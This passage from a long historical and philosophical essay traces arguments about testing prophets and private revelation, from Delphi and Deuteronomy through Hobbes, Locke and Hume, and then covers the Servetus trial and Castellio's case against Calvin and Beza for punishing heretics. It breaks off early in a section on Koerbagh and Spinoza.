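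Knowing about a distant stew shows only that the informant has unusual powers. Croesus would have been right to trust Delphi about the war if the tortoise also proved that a god was speaking, and if gods know the future and never mislead those who honour them. Much religious argument takes this form, in which a sign shows who is speaking and the speaker's character guarantees the rest of the message. But the Greeks did not think that unusual powers guaranteed honesty. In the *Iliad*, Zeus sends Agamemnon a false dream that promises him victory.

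Croesus eventually got his answer from the outcome of the war. No comparable outcome will ever show whether Christians should baptize infants, so anyone who trusts a prophet on such a question because his predictions came true can never check whether that trust was justified.

### Two tests for prophets

Biblical Israel needed a reliable test even more, because its law punished false prophets with death. The test in Deuteronomy 18, in the translation that the Posen Library reprints, is simple: if a prophet speaks in God's name and his oracle does not come true, God did not send it. Scriptural Mormonism's *The Jewish Study Bible on Deuteronomy 18:20-23* (2026) reproduces a scholarly note that explains this rule as an attempt to decide between prophets who both claim to speak for God but contradict each other. The note calls the solution "not free of difficulty".

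One difficulty with this test is timing. Early in the sixth century BC, the prophet Hananiah announced in Jerusalem that God would break Babylon's power within two years. Jeremiah, also speaking for God, had been telling the king of Judah to submit to Babylon. The king had to choose a policy at once, but the test would not give a result until the two years were up. Jeremiah could only reply to Hananiah that people would recognize a prophet of peace when his word came true.

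A failed prophecy does not prove that a prophet is false, either. AlHaTorah's *Distinguishing Between True and False Prophets* observes that part of a prophet's job seems to be ensuring that his prophecies do not come true. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented and God spared them.

Deuteronomy 13 deals with the opposite case, a prophet whose sign comes true but who then tells people to worship another god. They must put him to death anyway, because God is using him to test them. A commentary that Mormonr reproduces compares this to a Hittite treaty in which an overlord tells his vassal to believe the written message if an envoy's spoken one differs from it. Israel's equivalent of the written message was the Ten Commandments.

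An Israelite who followed this rule would have avoided Croesus's mistake, because he would not have trusted everything else a prophet said on the basis of an impressive sign. But the rule helps only people who already trust a text, and they cannot use it to check whether the text came from God. It would also require people to reject the founder of any new religion, even a true one, and Jewish critics of Christianity used it against Jesus. Fortier (2022), in *Discerning Between True and False Prophets in Jeremiah*, notes that biblical scholars have long recognized how hard the Bible's criteria are to apply.

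### Priests, demons and a golden tooth

Most seventeenth-century Christians believed that demons had spoken through pagan oracles such as Delphi and had fallen silent at the coming of Christ. In 1683 Anthonie van Dale, a physician in Haarlem, attacked both beliefs in a learned Latin book. According to *The Cessation of the Oracles* (Sweetman, 2022), he held that the oracles owed their reputation to cunning priests and credulous clients, and that the emperor Constantine's decrees had ended them. Three years later, Fontenelle reworked the book in French for ladies and gentlemen who preferred not to read Latin.

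Fontenelle granted that demons exist and could have made statues speak if God had allowed it, but he found nothing in scripture to show that God had. He then examined the stories that Christians had relied on. In one, the god Serapis reveals the Trinity to an ancient Egyptian king called Thulis. Fontenelle objected that the Ptolemies, the later Greek rulers of Egypt, had probably brought Serapis to the country, and that Thulis was not one of them. He also found the oracle suspiciously clear, since it explained Christian mysteries better than the biblical prophets had.

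He also argued that a good God would not let demons make statues talk, because people can protect themselves against a cheating priest by looking behind the statue but have no defence against a real demon. But in Deuteronomy 13 God allows a false prophet's signs to come true, though he warns the Israelites beforehand, and this weakens the argument.

Fontenelle's best-known passage is about a boy in Silesia who was said in 1593 to have grown a golden tooth. A professor of medicine named Horst wrote that the tooth was partly natural and partly miraculous, and that God had sent it to comfort Christians whom the Turks were afflicting. Three other scholars wrote books for and against. Then a goldsmith examined the tooth and found a thin plate of gold skillfully fitted over it. Fontenelle concluded that people should make sure of a fact before they look for its cause.

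Horst had not fully verified the claim. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Boy with the Golden Tooth*, he examined the boy, and a touchstone, a dark stone on which soft metals leave a streak, confirmed that the gold was real. But the streak comes only from the surface, so a gold-covered tooth would pass as easily as a solid gold one. Horst had shown that the metal was gold and concluded that the boy had grown it. Croesus had made much the same mistake, drawing a conclusion that his test, though sound, did not support.

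In 1707 the French Jesuit Jean-François Baltus published a reply, which appeared in English as *An answer to Mr. de Fontenelle's History of oracles* (1709). He defended the early Church's view that demons had spoken through the oracles, but conceded that the oracles had fallen silent gradually, as the gospel spread. Fontenelle never answered. According to the biographical entry *Baltus, John Francis*, the scholar Jean Le Clerc criticized the book, and Baltus wrote a second volume in response.

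Baltus also gained an ally in Jean Venant Bouchet, a Jesuit missionary in South India. Around 1710 Bouchet wrote to him about a man near Tiruchirapalli who gave oracles in a weekly trance that left him violently ill. The spirit promised that the possessions would end if the man went to a certain temple. He died there in convulsions, so the promise came true literally, like the one to Croesus. Bouchet argued that nobody carries a fraud that far. Sweetman notes that Bouchet's English translator found him "surprisingly credulous", but Bouchet had a point against anyone who attributed every oracle to fraud, though this doesn't show that a demon was at work. Pirocchi, in *The Great Pan is Dead!*, points out that van Dale and Fontenelle explained supposed miracles by natural causes as well as by fraud, and an illness would explain this death at least as well as a demon would.

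### The inner light

Christians who rejected Apollo still had to say how they recognized the voice of their own God. John Calvin gave the most influential Protestant answer in the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, which reached its final Latin edition in 1559. Catholics asked how anyone could know that scripture came from God unless the Church told them. Calvin replied that they might as well ask how people tell light from darkness or sweet from bitter. He described scripture as self-authenticating and held that believers become certain of it through the inner witness of the Holy Spirit, who had also spoken through the prophets. He thought arguments from the Bible's age or its fulfilled prophecies could help people who already believed.

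Calvin insisted that the Spirit only confirms what the Bible already contains, and he devoted a chapter of the book to attacking people who set scripture aside for the Spirit's direct teaching. So a Calvinist recognizes scripture by the Spirit and then tests any supposed spirit by scripture. Calvin could deny that this is circular reasoning by saying that recognizing scripture is like tasting sugar, since a person who tastes sugar does not infer that it is sweet. But people disagree about scripture far more than they do about the taste of sugar, which weakens the comparison.

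Münster, in north-western Germany, was the case that frightened Calvin's generation. Anabaptists baptized adults rather than infants. Most were peaceful, and van Dale later came from one of their congregations. But in February 1534 followers of Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem who believed himself a prophet, took control of the city and drove out residents who refused baptism. Matthys foretold that the world would end at Easter. On Easter Sunday he led a few men out against the bishop's besieging army and was killed. His prophecy had failed, but the regime survived. A young tailor, Jan of Leiden, took his place, introduced polygamy, and became king on the word of another prophet. The bishop's troops did not retake Münster until June 1535.

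English critics often mentioned Münster together with James Nayler, although Nayler had hurt nobody. He was a leading preacher among the Quakers, who believed that every person could receive direct guidance from an inward light. In October 1656 he rode into Bristol while his followers sang "Holy, holy, holy", as if he were Christ entering Jerusalem. He told his examiners that he claimed no glory for himself and that God had commanded him to do it as a sign. Parliament voted 96 to 82 against executing him, and ordered the hangman to whip him, brand a B for blasphemer on his forehead and bore through his tongue with a hot iron.

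### Hobbes on the man who says God spoke to him

Thomas Hobbes had examined claims like Nayler's five years earlier in *Leviathan* (1651), a defence of strong government that he wrote in exile during the upheavals of the English civil wars. The argument opens the book's third part, Hobbes's *Of a Christian Common-Wealth*, and goes roughly as follows:

1. God speaks to people either directly or through someone to whom he has already spoken directly.
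2. Those to whom he speaks directly may understand well enough that he has done so.
3. Everyone else has only their report, and a person who makes such a report may be mistaken or lying.
4. Whatever form the report takes, it has an ordinary explanation.
5. So nobody has a duty to believe it unless it comes with marks that others can recognize.
6. Scripture requires two marks together, a miracle and agreement with the established religion, and miracles have ceased.

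It follows that no private person can now oblige others to accept his revelations. The fourth premise has the most famous line. A man who says that God spoke to him in a dream, Hobbes writes, is saying only that "he dreamed that God spake to him". A man who has seen a vision was half asleep, and a man who feels inspired has a strong desire to speak or a high opinion of himself. (Spinoza would later put the biblical prophets' visions down to their vivid imaginations.)

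Hobbes took the sixth premise from the two chapters of Deuteronomy. A prophet can predict something for a date after all his listeners are dead, or give no date at all, so Hobbes accepted only signs that happen at once or soon. He also collected biblical stories in which prophets fail to tell whether other prophets are genuine. In one, four hundred prophets advise the king of Israel about a war, and only Micaiah is genuine. In another, a true prophet believes an old prophet who lies to him about a message from God.

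Hobbes asserts without argument that miracles have ceased. Catholics, who still reported them, denied this. His second mark also served a political purpose. He read Deuteronomy's warning against revolt from God as a warning against revolt from the king, so he considered a prophet who stirred up rebellion false, however many miracles the prophet performed. A sovereign who claimed a revelation could not make his subjects believe it, but he could forbid them to contradict it by word or deed, so dissenters gained no right to say in public that he was wrong.

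### Locke's circle

Locke added a chapter called "Of Enthusiasm" to the fourth edition of his main philosophical work in 1700. *Enthusiasm* was the usual name for a mistaken belief that one is directly inspired by God, and according to Boespflug and Pasnau, in *Locke on Enthusiasm*, the English applied it above all to the Quakers. Hobbes had asked why other people should believe the prophet. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, asked why the prophet should believe himself. His argument has five premises:

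1. A person who loves truth believes a proposition only as firmly as the evidence for it allows.
2. Whatever God reveals is true, so the only thing to establish about a supposed revelation is that God revealed it.
3. Seeing that a proposition is true is different from seeing that it comes from God.
4. The enthusiast has no evidence that it comes from God except the strength of his own conviction.
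5. Strength of conviction is no evidence, because people hold contradictory opinions with equal strength.

The enthusiast's belief is therefore groundless, even if it happens to be true. Locke explains the third premise with an example from geometry. Someone may see that one of Euclid's theorems is true without any reason to think that God put it in his mind. Even if the idea came to him in some strange way, another spirit might have sent it. And if he can prove the theorem, he does not need a revelation.

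A man in Nayler's position, asked why he believes his message, says that God revealed it. Asked how he knows that, he says that he feels overwhelmingly certain. He is using his certainty to prove the revelation and the revelation to justify his certainty. Locke says of such people that "they are sure, because they are sure", and observes that Paul was just as sure of being right when he was persecuting Christians.

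Locke thought that people who impose a belief on themselves without evidence are dangerous to others, because they will hardly hesitate to impose it on their neighbours. Locke's case against the magistrate's use of force does not depend on this claim, since it also covers rulers whose beliefs are well founded.

Locke's remedy was to require evidence from outside the conviction. A supposed revelation is safe to accept if it agrees with reason or scripture. Failing that, it needs an outward sign, such as those God gave to Moses, who saw a bush burn without being consumed and a rod turn into a serpent. Locke allowed that God sometimes enlightens people without a sign, but then what they learn must agree with scripture and reason. So a revelation without a sign can require only what people already had good reason to do.

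Robert Barclay, the leading Quaker theologian, answered in 1678 that the inner light never contradicts scripture or reason but does not need to be tested by them, because it is "evident and clear of itself". He compared it to the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, which nobody proves from anything more certain. Boespflug and Pasnau think this position was far from absurd. Locke too held that some truths force themselves on the mind like bright sunshine, and he said little more about why people should trust them. In 1695, the year he decided to write against enthusiasm, he told a friend that the teaching of the gospel had become "clearer than the noonday sun" to him as he read the New Testament.

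Locke defends himself by limiting self-evidence to propositions in which the mind sees directly how one idea is connected with another, as it sees that three is more than two. "God wants me to ride into Bristol" is not such a proposition. People who understand the arithmetic also all agree about it, while people who claim an inner light disagree with one another. Barclay could explain the conflict by saying that only the pure in heart see clearly, and the Cambridge preacher John Smith had said that people who missed the light must have defiled their souls. Luther had explained disagreement about scripture in the same way, and any side in a dispute can give this explanation.

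### Outward signs

In 1706, two years after Locke's death, several young Huguenots arrived in London and began to prophesy in trances. They came from the Cévennes, a mountain region where Huguenots had risen against Louis XIV, and Londoners called them the French Prophets. Their followers included Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, a mathematician and friend of Isaac Newton. When another follower, Thomas Emes, died in December 1707, the group predicted that he would rise from his grave in Bunhill Fields on 25 May 1708.

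It was the kind of prediction Hobbes had asked for, with a named man, a known grave and a date five months away. A large crowd came to watch and the authorities posted guards, but Emes did not rise. John Lacy, a wealthy English convert, published reasons for the failure, and the group carried on prophesying, though with less success. Believers could excuse the failure by citing Jonah, whose prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed also went unfulfilled, so the test was useful mainly to people who had not yet made up their minds.

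If Emes had risen, the spectators would have seen the sign themselves, but everyone else would have had to rely on their testimony. The Scottish philosopher David Hume based his argument against miracles on this difference in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If, to use invented figures, one dead person in a billion really rises and people falsely report a resurrection after one death in a million, there will be about a thousand false reports for every true one. Hume added that people enjoy wonders, that no miracle had ever had enough educated and honest witnesses, and that the miracles of rival religions count as evidence against each other.

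The Welsh minister Richard Price replied to Hume in 1767 that people rightly believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number, although the odds against any particular number are enormous. He was right that improbability alone is not enough reason to reject testimony, but a newspaper has no special reason to print one wrong number instead of another, while people have always had reasons to invent miracles. Hume's argument is a problem for Locke because Locke's readers had only an ancient report of the burning bush, which Locke accepted as part of a revelation that signs had already confirmed.

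### Knowing and showing that one knows

Locke assumes that a person should not trust a conviction if he cannot show where it came from. Two American philosophers later challenged this assumption. William Alston argued in *Perceiving God* (1991) that nobody can prove the senses reliable without relying on them in the proof. A man who doubts his eyes looks again, or asks a friend what she sees and so trusts his ears. Alston thought people are still reasonable to rely on perception, because it is an established practice with its own ways of catching mistakes. He claimed the same for the Christian practice of forming beliefs about God from experience, which is checked against scripture, tradition and the effects on a person's life. He considered it a double standard to demand outside proof for one practice and not the other. He admitted that disagreement between religions weakens his case, since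 people do not disagree in a similar way about ordinary physical objects.

Alvin Plantinga drew on Calvin in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), where he held that a true belief counts as knowledge if the believer holds it firmly enough and it comes from faculties that are working properly, in the right conditions, according to a design aimed at truth. If God exists and the Holy Spirit works as Calvin thought, an ordinary believer may know that the gospel is true without any argument for it. Matthys could have said the same of his own prophecies. Plantinga can answer that saying so would not have made it true, and that if God had not spoken to Matthys, the prophecies were not knowledge. Plantinga argued that anyone who denies that Christians know Christianity is true must first show that it is false. He did not claim to prove that it is true.

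In an earlier paper, Plantinga imagined that an incriminating letter about him has vanished from his department chairman's office. He had a motive to steal it, he has done such things before, and a reliable colleague reports seeing him slip into the room. But he spent the afternoon walking alone in the woods and remembers it clearly. He knows he is innocent despite the evidence, and it would be absurd for him to doubt it because he cannot convince anyone else.

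The example works well against Locke. But the colleagues, who do not share his memory, are also reasonable in thinking him guilty, and he cannot fairly call them stubborn. Hobbes had allowed for this in his second premise, granting that a person to whom God speaks may know it well enough. His conclusion was about the listeners, and Alston and Plantinga give them no new reason to believe.

A private revelation may therefore be a good enough reason for the person who receives it to fast or give away his money, but it is a much worse reason for punishing people who do not believe him. Even if God really had spoken to Jan Matthys, the citizens of Münster had only his and his friends' word for it when they had to choose between baptism and exile in February 1534.

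## Heresy and certainty: Castellio against Calvin

John Calvin said that he taught only what the Bible contains, where any reader could find it. Unlike Jan Matthys, he did not ask anyone to trust a private revelation. Yet in 1553 he helped bring about the execution of Michael Servetus, who had also read the Bible closely but reached different conclusions.

Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician, believed that the Church had gone wrong in 325, when the Council of Nicaea endorsed what became the doctrine of the Trinity, which holds that Father, Son and Holy Spirit are three persons in one God. He also called infant baptism an invention of the devil. He lived under a false name in Vienne, in south-eastern France, where he went to mass, treated patients and secretly had about a thousand copies of his *Restitution of Christianity* printed. He had already sent Calvin the manuscript and many letters.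 According to Philip Schaff's *History of the Christian Church*, a detailed nineteenth-century account, Calvin told his fellow minister Guillaume Farel in 1546 that if Servetus came to Geneva, "I shall never suffer him to depart alive".

### The trial in Geneva

The Catholics caught Servetus first. In February 1553 Guillaume Trie, a Protestant living in Geneva, wrote to a Catholic cousin in Lyon and revealed that a doctor in Vienne was Servetus. When the inquisitor wanted proof, Trie supplied letters that Servetus had written to Calvin, and said he had struggled to get them from Calvin. Calvin denied that he was behind the denunciation. The earliest systematic account of the affair is a short pamphlet that scholars now attribute to Sebastian Castellio. As Wierciochin (2015) points out in *Écrire contre l'intolérance*, the pamphlet repeats the suspicion that Calvin wrote the first letter himself,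 but only as something that other people said. Schaff, who admired Calvin, clears him of direct involvement in the denunciation but not of indirect involvement. Servetus escaped from prison in April, and the court at Vienne burned his effigy instead.

Servetus then went to Geneva, for reasons nobody has established, and someone recognized him in church on 13 August. He was arrested although he had committed no offence in the city, and Calvin freely admitted that he had caused the arrest. Genevan law required an accuser to go to prison with the man he accused, so Calvin's secretary acted as the accuser, using 38 articles that Calvin had drawn up. Calvin then argued the theology against Servetus in person and in writing. Servetus asked for a lawyer, but the attorney-general objected that the law forbade it and that the case showed "not one jot of apparent innocence which requires an attorney".

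The Little Council, a body of twenty-five on which Calvin's opponents were strong, decided the case. During the trial it overruled Calvin by allowing a man he had excommunicated to take communion. It also asked the churches and governments of Zurich, Bern, Basel and Schaffhausen for their opinions. All of them condemned Servetus's doctrines, though none expressly recommended death. On 26 October the presiding magistrate, Ami Perrin, proposed acquitting Servetus and then proposed transferring the case to a larger council. He lost on both and walked out, and the remaining members sentenced Servetus to burn. Calvin asked them to behead Servetus instead, and they refused.

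Servetus died the next day on the hill of Champel, with his book tied to his side. He called on Jesus as "Son of the eternal God". Farel, who had walked with him to the stake, had tried in vain to make him say "eternal Son of God".

Calvin did not sentence Servetus, but he had him arrested and supplied the charges and most of the argument against him. Servetus did not champion toleration either. He had told the Council that the early Church did not try heresy in civil courts, but a month later he asked it to try Calvin, get rid of him as a sorcerer, and give him Calvin's property.

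### Calvin's defence

Some people objected before the fire was lit. Matteo Gribaldi, an Italian jurist who was in Geneva during the trial, said that nobody should suffer for a mistaken doctrine, because each person's faith is free. David Joris, an Anabaptist hiding in Basel under another name, wrote that the magistrates should at most banish Servetus. Calvin answered his critics in the *Defensio orthodoxae fidei* ("Defence of the Orthodox Faith"), which he wrote in four weeks and published early in 1554. Plath (2019), in *Sebastian Castellio*, the introduction to an edition of Castellio's reply, notes that Calvin's general remarks and self-defence take up only about 33 of its 262 pages. The rest documents and attacks Servetus's errors. The case for punishment goes roughly as follows:

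1. Rulers serve God, so they must protect his honour as well as public peace.
2. A person who blasphemes or attacks the foundations of religion dishonours God and leads other souls to ruin.
3. God commanded death for such people in the law of Moses, and the command still holds.
4. Scripture makes the foundations of religion certain, so a ruler can know when someone is attacking them.
5. A Christian ruler must therefore punish the attacker, if necessary with death.

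Calvin thought rulers should tolerate some errors, punish others moderately, and reserve the death penalty for the gravest.

Calvin's first premise makes his argument different from Augustine's, which compared the persecutor to a doctor. Calvin wrote that when God's glory is at stake, humanity "must be almost obliterated from our memories". The objection that burning a man does not convert him doesn't answer this argument. Théodore de Bèze (Beza) made this explicit in the book he published in Calvin's support that August. As Panetta (2022) explains in *Heresy and Authority in the Thought of Théodore de Bèze*, Beza thought punishment should avenge God's honour, stop the heresy from spreading and deter others. Calvin and Beza could therefore give up the claim that force corrects error and keep the rest of the case for compulsion.

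Many Protestants had seen Catholics burn their friends, and some concluded that no ruler should punish anyone for religion. Calvin considered these people well-meaning but confused. He thought Catholic rulers did wrong because they were attacking the truth, and that rulers who defended the truth still had the right to punish heretics. When a judge hangs an innocent man, people likewise blame the judge for getting the facts wrong, and few conclude that courts should let murderers go. But courts have a recognized method for finding out who committed a murder, and Calvin needed the fourth premise to give religious courts an equally good method.

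The third premise was also open to attack. Castellio held that Christ had replaced the penalties of Moses with spiritual ones. Beza answered that the ceremonies of Jewish law had lapsed, but that its judicial rules still bound Christians wherever they expressed natural justice. He took their resemblance to Greek and Roman law as evidence that they did. The resemblance supports him less than he thought, because Athens executed Socrates partly for not honouring the city's gods. If the ancient codes share a principle here, it is that each state may punish dissent from its own religion, whether that religion is true or false.

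### Anyone who disagrees with us

Calvin took the young scholar Castellio into his house in Strasbourg, and in 1541 put him in charge of the college at Geneva. Rufus Jones's *Sebastian Castellio: a Forgotten Prophet* describes how they fell out. Castellio read the Song of Songs as a love poem rather than an allegory of Christ and the Church, and he could not accept the catechism's account of Christ's descent into hell. Calvin blocked his ordination. Castellio moved to Basel, where he was so poor that he fished driftwood out of the Rhine. He translated the whole Bible into Latin and French there.

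Castellio answered the burning of Servetus with *De haereticis, an sint persequendi* ("On Heretics, Whether They Should Be Persecuted"), published in March 1554 under false names and with a false place of printing. Most of it is an anthology of writers who had spoken against persecution, including Augustine, Luther and Calvin, who was greatly annoyed to be included.

Castellio began by observing that, in practice, people use the word "heretic" for "anyone who disagrees with us". Catholics, Lutherans, Zwinglians and Anabaptists all applied it to one another. He found a narrower meaning in the Bible, where a heretic is a person who stays obstinate after repeated warnings, and Paul's instruction is to avoid him. Later that year, in *Contra libellum Calvini* ("Against Calvin's Little Book"), Castellio complained that Calvin had written a whole book about punishing heretics without defining the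 word.

Beza recognized that this argument was strong, and defined a heretic as someone who pretends to be pious, refuses to obey the Church after repeated admonition, and breaks its peace by putting forward false doctrine. This definition excludes Jews and Muslims, who never joined the Church. It also excludes people who err but are willing to learn, and even Catholics who leave Protestants alone. Panetta shows that modern historians have often wrongly credited Beza with a definition that covers almost everybody.

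Beza's definition of a heretic answers Castellio's charge that consistent persecutors would have to kill most of mankind, but it gives much less protection to a man in Servetus's position. Someone has to decide which doctrine is false and whether the accused is only pretending to be pious, and Beza gave the interpretation of scripture to the ministers. A persistent critic of their doctrine therefore faced a tribunal advised by the people he was criticizing. Beza also changed whom he counted as heretics. In his political treatise of the 1570s he included "Papists", without explaining what had changed.

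### Doubt and the death penalty

Castellio's main argument is that the doctrines Christians dispute are not obvious. In the dedication, translated into English in Castellio's *About Heretics*, he writes that a Jew, a Turk and a Christian would all say that a brigand or a traitor deserves death, and that nobody writes books to prove it. Christians had written many books about baptism, the Lord's Supper and free will, and they still disagreed. If these matters were as obvious as the existence of one God, he argues, Christians would agree about them just as readily.

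He later turned this on Calvin, who said that the word of God was clearly on his side. Castellio asked why, in that case, Calvin had written so many books to prove what was evident. He added that it was obviously not evident to the people who died denying it. He also asked who had made Calvin the judge.

Castellio's argument does not prove that nobody knows the truth about baptism, because people sometimes deny what is evident out of pride or because they have not looked. He also exaggerated how much everyone agreed on. He wrote that all nations confessed one God, although Europeans had reached India and Mexico decades earlier and reported otherwise.

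But Castellio needed to show only that a conscientious court could be wrong, not that nobody knows the truth, because a court cannot give a burned man his life back. He read the parable in Matthew 13 this way. In it, a farmer finds weeds among his wheat and tells his servants to leave them until the harvest, in case they pull up the wheat as well. On his reading, God will sort the crop at the last judgement. A conference paper summarized in *Abstracts Castellio* observes that this appeal to God's sentence can stop people persecuting a heretic without leading them to respect him.

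Beza replied that the weeds were sinners in general. He added that mistakes had been just as possible in ancient Israel, and God had still ordered the execution of false prophets. Castellio answered that anyone who hears Deuteronomy's false prophet can recognize him, because he invites people to worship another god, whereas Servetus, whatever his errors, died praying to Christ.

Beza's more serious reply was that Castellio's doubts would destroy all religion. If scripture left the great questions open, he argued, God would be like the Sphinx, setting people riddles, and the Church would have no foundation. He called Castellio's circle "new Academics", after the ancient sceptics who held that nobody can grasp the truth. He also denied that the disputed doctrines were optional, because a Christian who did not understand what Christ had done, or how God chose the people he would save, could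 not understand his own salvation.

Panetta, who thinks historians have underrated Beza, calls this the weakest part of Beza's book and notes that it fills less than a fifth of it. Predestination seems necessary to a reader who already accepts the Calvinist account of salvation, which Castellio did not. Beza himself also had no answer to the sceptics' trilemma. If scripture were unclear, the Church would lose its foundation, but this is a reason to hope that scripture is clear rather than evidence that it is.

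Still, Beza had found a real difficulty. If disagreement makes a doctrine uncertain, it is hard to see which doctrines remain certain. Jews deny that Jesus was the Messiah, so by Castellio's test Christianity itself is not evident. Yet in *Contra libellum Calvini* Castellio called it certain that Jesus is the Son of God, which he could not have concluded from universal agreement.

The best way to repair Castellio's position is to distinguish the grounds a person needs to believe something from the grounds he needs to kill for it, as we can with private revelations. A Christian's grounds may be good enough for his own faith, but before he has a Jewish neighbour executed, he needs grounds that the neighbour could recognize too. On this reading, a believer can give up such executions without doubting anything he believes, as long as he admits that not everyone can recognize his reasons.

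Near the end of his life, Castellio tried to say more exactly what people should doubt in *De arte dubitandi* ("The Art of Doubting"), whose full title also includes the arts of believing, not knowing and knowing. He argued that the truths needed for salvation are clear and appeal to human reason, and that the command to believe against reason is the worst of all errors. He was not a sceptic, since he could doubt some doctrines and still hold that others can be known. But this would hardly have reassured Beza, because a church that asked reason to approve each article of its creed might well have lost several of them, with the Trinity among the first at risk. The work stayed in manuscript long after Castellio died in 1563, and Elisabeth Feist Hirsch's edition appeared only in 1981.

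### Killing a man and defending a doctrine

Calvin had asked how anyone could protect true doctrine if heretics went unpunished. Castellio replied in *Contra libellum Calvini*, in what became the most famous sentence of the controversy, that to kill a man is "not to defend a doctrine, but is to kill a ...". He argued that the magistrates should have protected Calvin if Servetus had tried to murder him, but that Servetus had fought with arguments and Calvin should have answered in the same way.

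This is right as a point about evidence, since Servetus's death made no difference to whether the Trinity is in the Bible. But Calvin and Beza wanted to keep a doctrine from spreading, and killing its author and burning his book may do that. Only a handful of copies of the *Restitution* survived, and Castellio complained that he could not get hold of one. On the other hand, Calvin said he wrote the *Defensio* partly because Servetus's errors had not been buried with him and he heard they were spreading.

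Beza also denied that rulers should punish only robbers and murderers. He reasoned, much as Aristotle had, that people form societies to live as happily as possible, that the happiest society has the best citizens, and that good citizens do their duty to God as well as to each other. He concluded that a magistrate who ignored religion would be neglecting half his job. Beza did not think that punishing heretics meant policing thoughts, because he considered spreading heresy an outward act, like theft.

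Castellio had warned that this doctrine would arm the Protestants' enemies, since Catholic kings also thought they were suppressing heresy. Bayle later developed this objection into the argument that if the true church had a right to persecute, every church would use it, since each believes itself true. Beza answered Castellio that God had known about the danger when he gave the command, and that nobody abolishes courts because some judges are bad. He held that when a ruler ordered something impious, his subjects should disobey and pray, and leave resistance to lower magistrates.

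This position is consistent, and it was brave for a man whose fellow Protestants were being burned in France. But a man wrongly convicted of theft can clear his name if the missing purse turns up. Beza could name no similar evidence that would show a Catholic judge that he had burned a Christian for telling the truth.

### When morals are in dispute

Castellio could doubt so much doctrine because he considered living a good life more central to religion. In the dedication he imagines a prince who tells his subjects to put on white robes and wait for him. When the prince arrives, he finds them killing each other over whether he will come on horseback or by chariot. The robes stand for a good life. Castellio thought everyone knew what a good life was, because God had written the moral law in every human heart, and that it made no difference whether the person living it was a Catholic, a Lutheran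 or an Anabaptist.

People disagreed about morals as well as doctrine. The rulers of Münster had thought polygamy right, and Beza cited Anabaptist ideas about marriage as an example of bad doctrine producing bad conduct. The burning of Servetus was itself a moral question. Philip Melanchthon, Luther's closest colleague and by reputation the gentlest of the Reformers, wrote to congratulate Geneva on it. He and Castellio could both consult the Bible and their consciences, yet they disagreed about whether the Council had committed a crime. People also wrote books on both sides, so by Castellio's own test it was not evident that burning heretics was wrong.

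In such cases his argument still gives a court reason not to kill a man for holding a moral opinion that careful people share, since the court may be mistaken and cannot undo an execution. It helps much less when the dispute is about an act. A magistrate who is unsure about infant baptism can let each family decide, and nobody outside the family suffers for it, but one who is unsure whether a person may own another cannot be neutral in this way. If he waits until the slaveholders agree with the slaves, the slaves remain enslaved. He needs a view about who is being harmed, and Castellio, who thought everyone already had the same view, gave no method for reaching one.

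### Whom Castellio would have punished

Castellio sorted people into the pious, who live justly; the impious, who are atheists, blasphemers and apostates; and a middle group, who believe in God and the Bible but misunderstand them. He wanted to protect the middle group and to hand the impious to the magistrate, "not because of their religion, which they lack", but for impiety. In a manuscript fragment of *Contra libellum Calvini*, he wrote that he would have been glad to see Servetus die if Servetus had called God a demon. Plath found that the first printed edition softened this to being glad to see him punished.

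The exception came uncomfortably close to covering Servetus, whose case Castellio was arguing, because the Genevan court had also condemned him for blasphemy. Servetus had called the Trinity a three-headed Cerberus, the dog that guards the underworld in Greek myth, but explained that he meant his opponents' false Trinity and not the true one. Castellio saw him as a believer who had misunderstood a doctrine, and could accept that he had not insulted God. Calvin thought that the Trinity was God and that Servetus had insulted him. A judge has to know what God is like to decide whether a remark is blasphemy, so he would have to settle the same obscure questions that Castellio wanted to keep out of court.

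### From Basel to the Netherlands

Little of this reached print while Castellio was alive. After *De haereticis*, the censors in Basel watched him more closely, and *Contra libellum Calvini* circulated only in secret copies. His long reply to Beza, finished by 1555, remained unpublished until 1971. He did publish *Advice to a Desolate France* in 1562, as the French civil wars began, in which he urged Catholics and Huguenots to stop forcing each other's consciences.

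One of the secret copies travelled to the Netherlands, probably during Castellio's lifetime. By 1612 the Dutch Reformed Church was splitting over predestination. The Remonstrants, followers of the theologian Jacobus Arminius, rejected the strict Calvinist doctrine, and the Counter-Remonstrants wanted them to conform. Reinier Telle, an Amsterdam writer close to the Remonstrants, had *Contra libellum Calvini* printed without naming its author or printer. He added other texts by Castellio on toleration and a preface praising him as a defender of freedom of conscience. In 1619 the Synod of Dort, a national church assembly, condemned the Remonstrants' teaching, and their ministers had to give up their pulpits or leave the country. Dutch readers nevertheless kept using Castellio's work, and *De haereticis* appeared in Dutch at Amsterdam in 1663.

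## Prophecy and obedience: Spinoza's defence of free thought

In 1668, five years after Castellio's *De haereticis* came out in Dutch in Amsterdam, the city tried Adriaan Koerbagh, a doctor and lawyer in his thirties, for blasphemy. One of his two offending books was a dictionary of loanwords that ridiculed traditional religious doctrines. He held that Jesus was not divine, that God is identical with nature, and that miracles are impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy* (2008), Baruch Spinoza shared all these views, but Koerbagh published them under his own name and in Dutch, which ordinary readers could understand.

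Koerbagh hid in Leiden in disguise until the authorities offered a reward and someone betrayed him (*Biographisch woordenboek van protestantsche godgeleerden in Nederland*). On 27 July, in the torture room of the town hall, he heard a demand that the court cut off his right thumb, bore through his tongue with an awl, burn his books and imprison him for thirty years (Leeuwenburgh 2024). The court sentenced him to ten years in prison, a huge fine and ten years of exile, according to *Death of a purist* (History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences, 2020). He died in prison in October 1669.

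Nobody knows how close Spinoza and Koerbagh were. The lexicon entry *Koerbagh, Adriaan (1632-1669)* places Koerbagh in the inner core of Spinoza's Amsterdam friends, but adds that someone seems to have carefully removed his name from Spinoza's published letters. Israel (2021) discusses one letter that may have been to him, in which Spinoza reminds a doctor friend about some conserve of red roses the friend had promised. Koerbagh's dictionary has a long article on that remedy.

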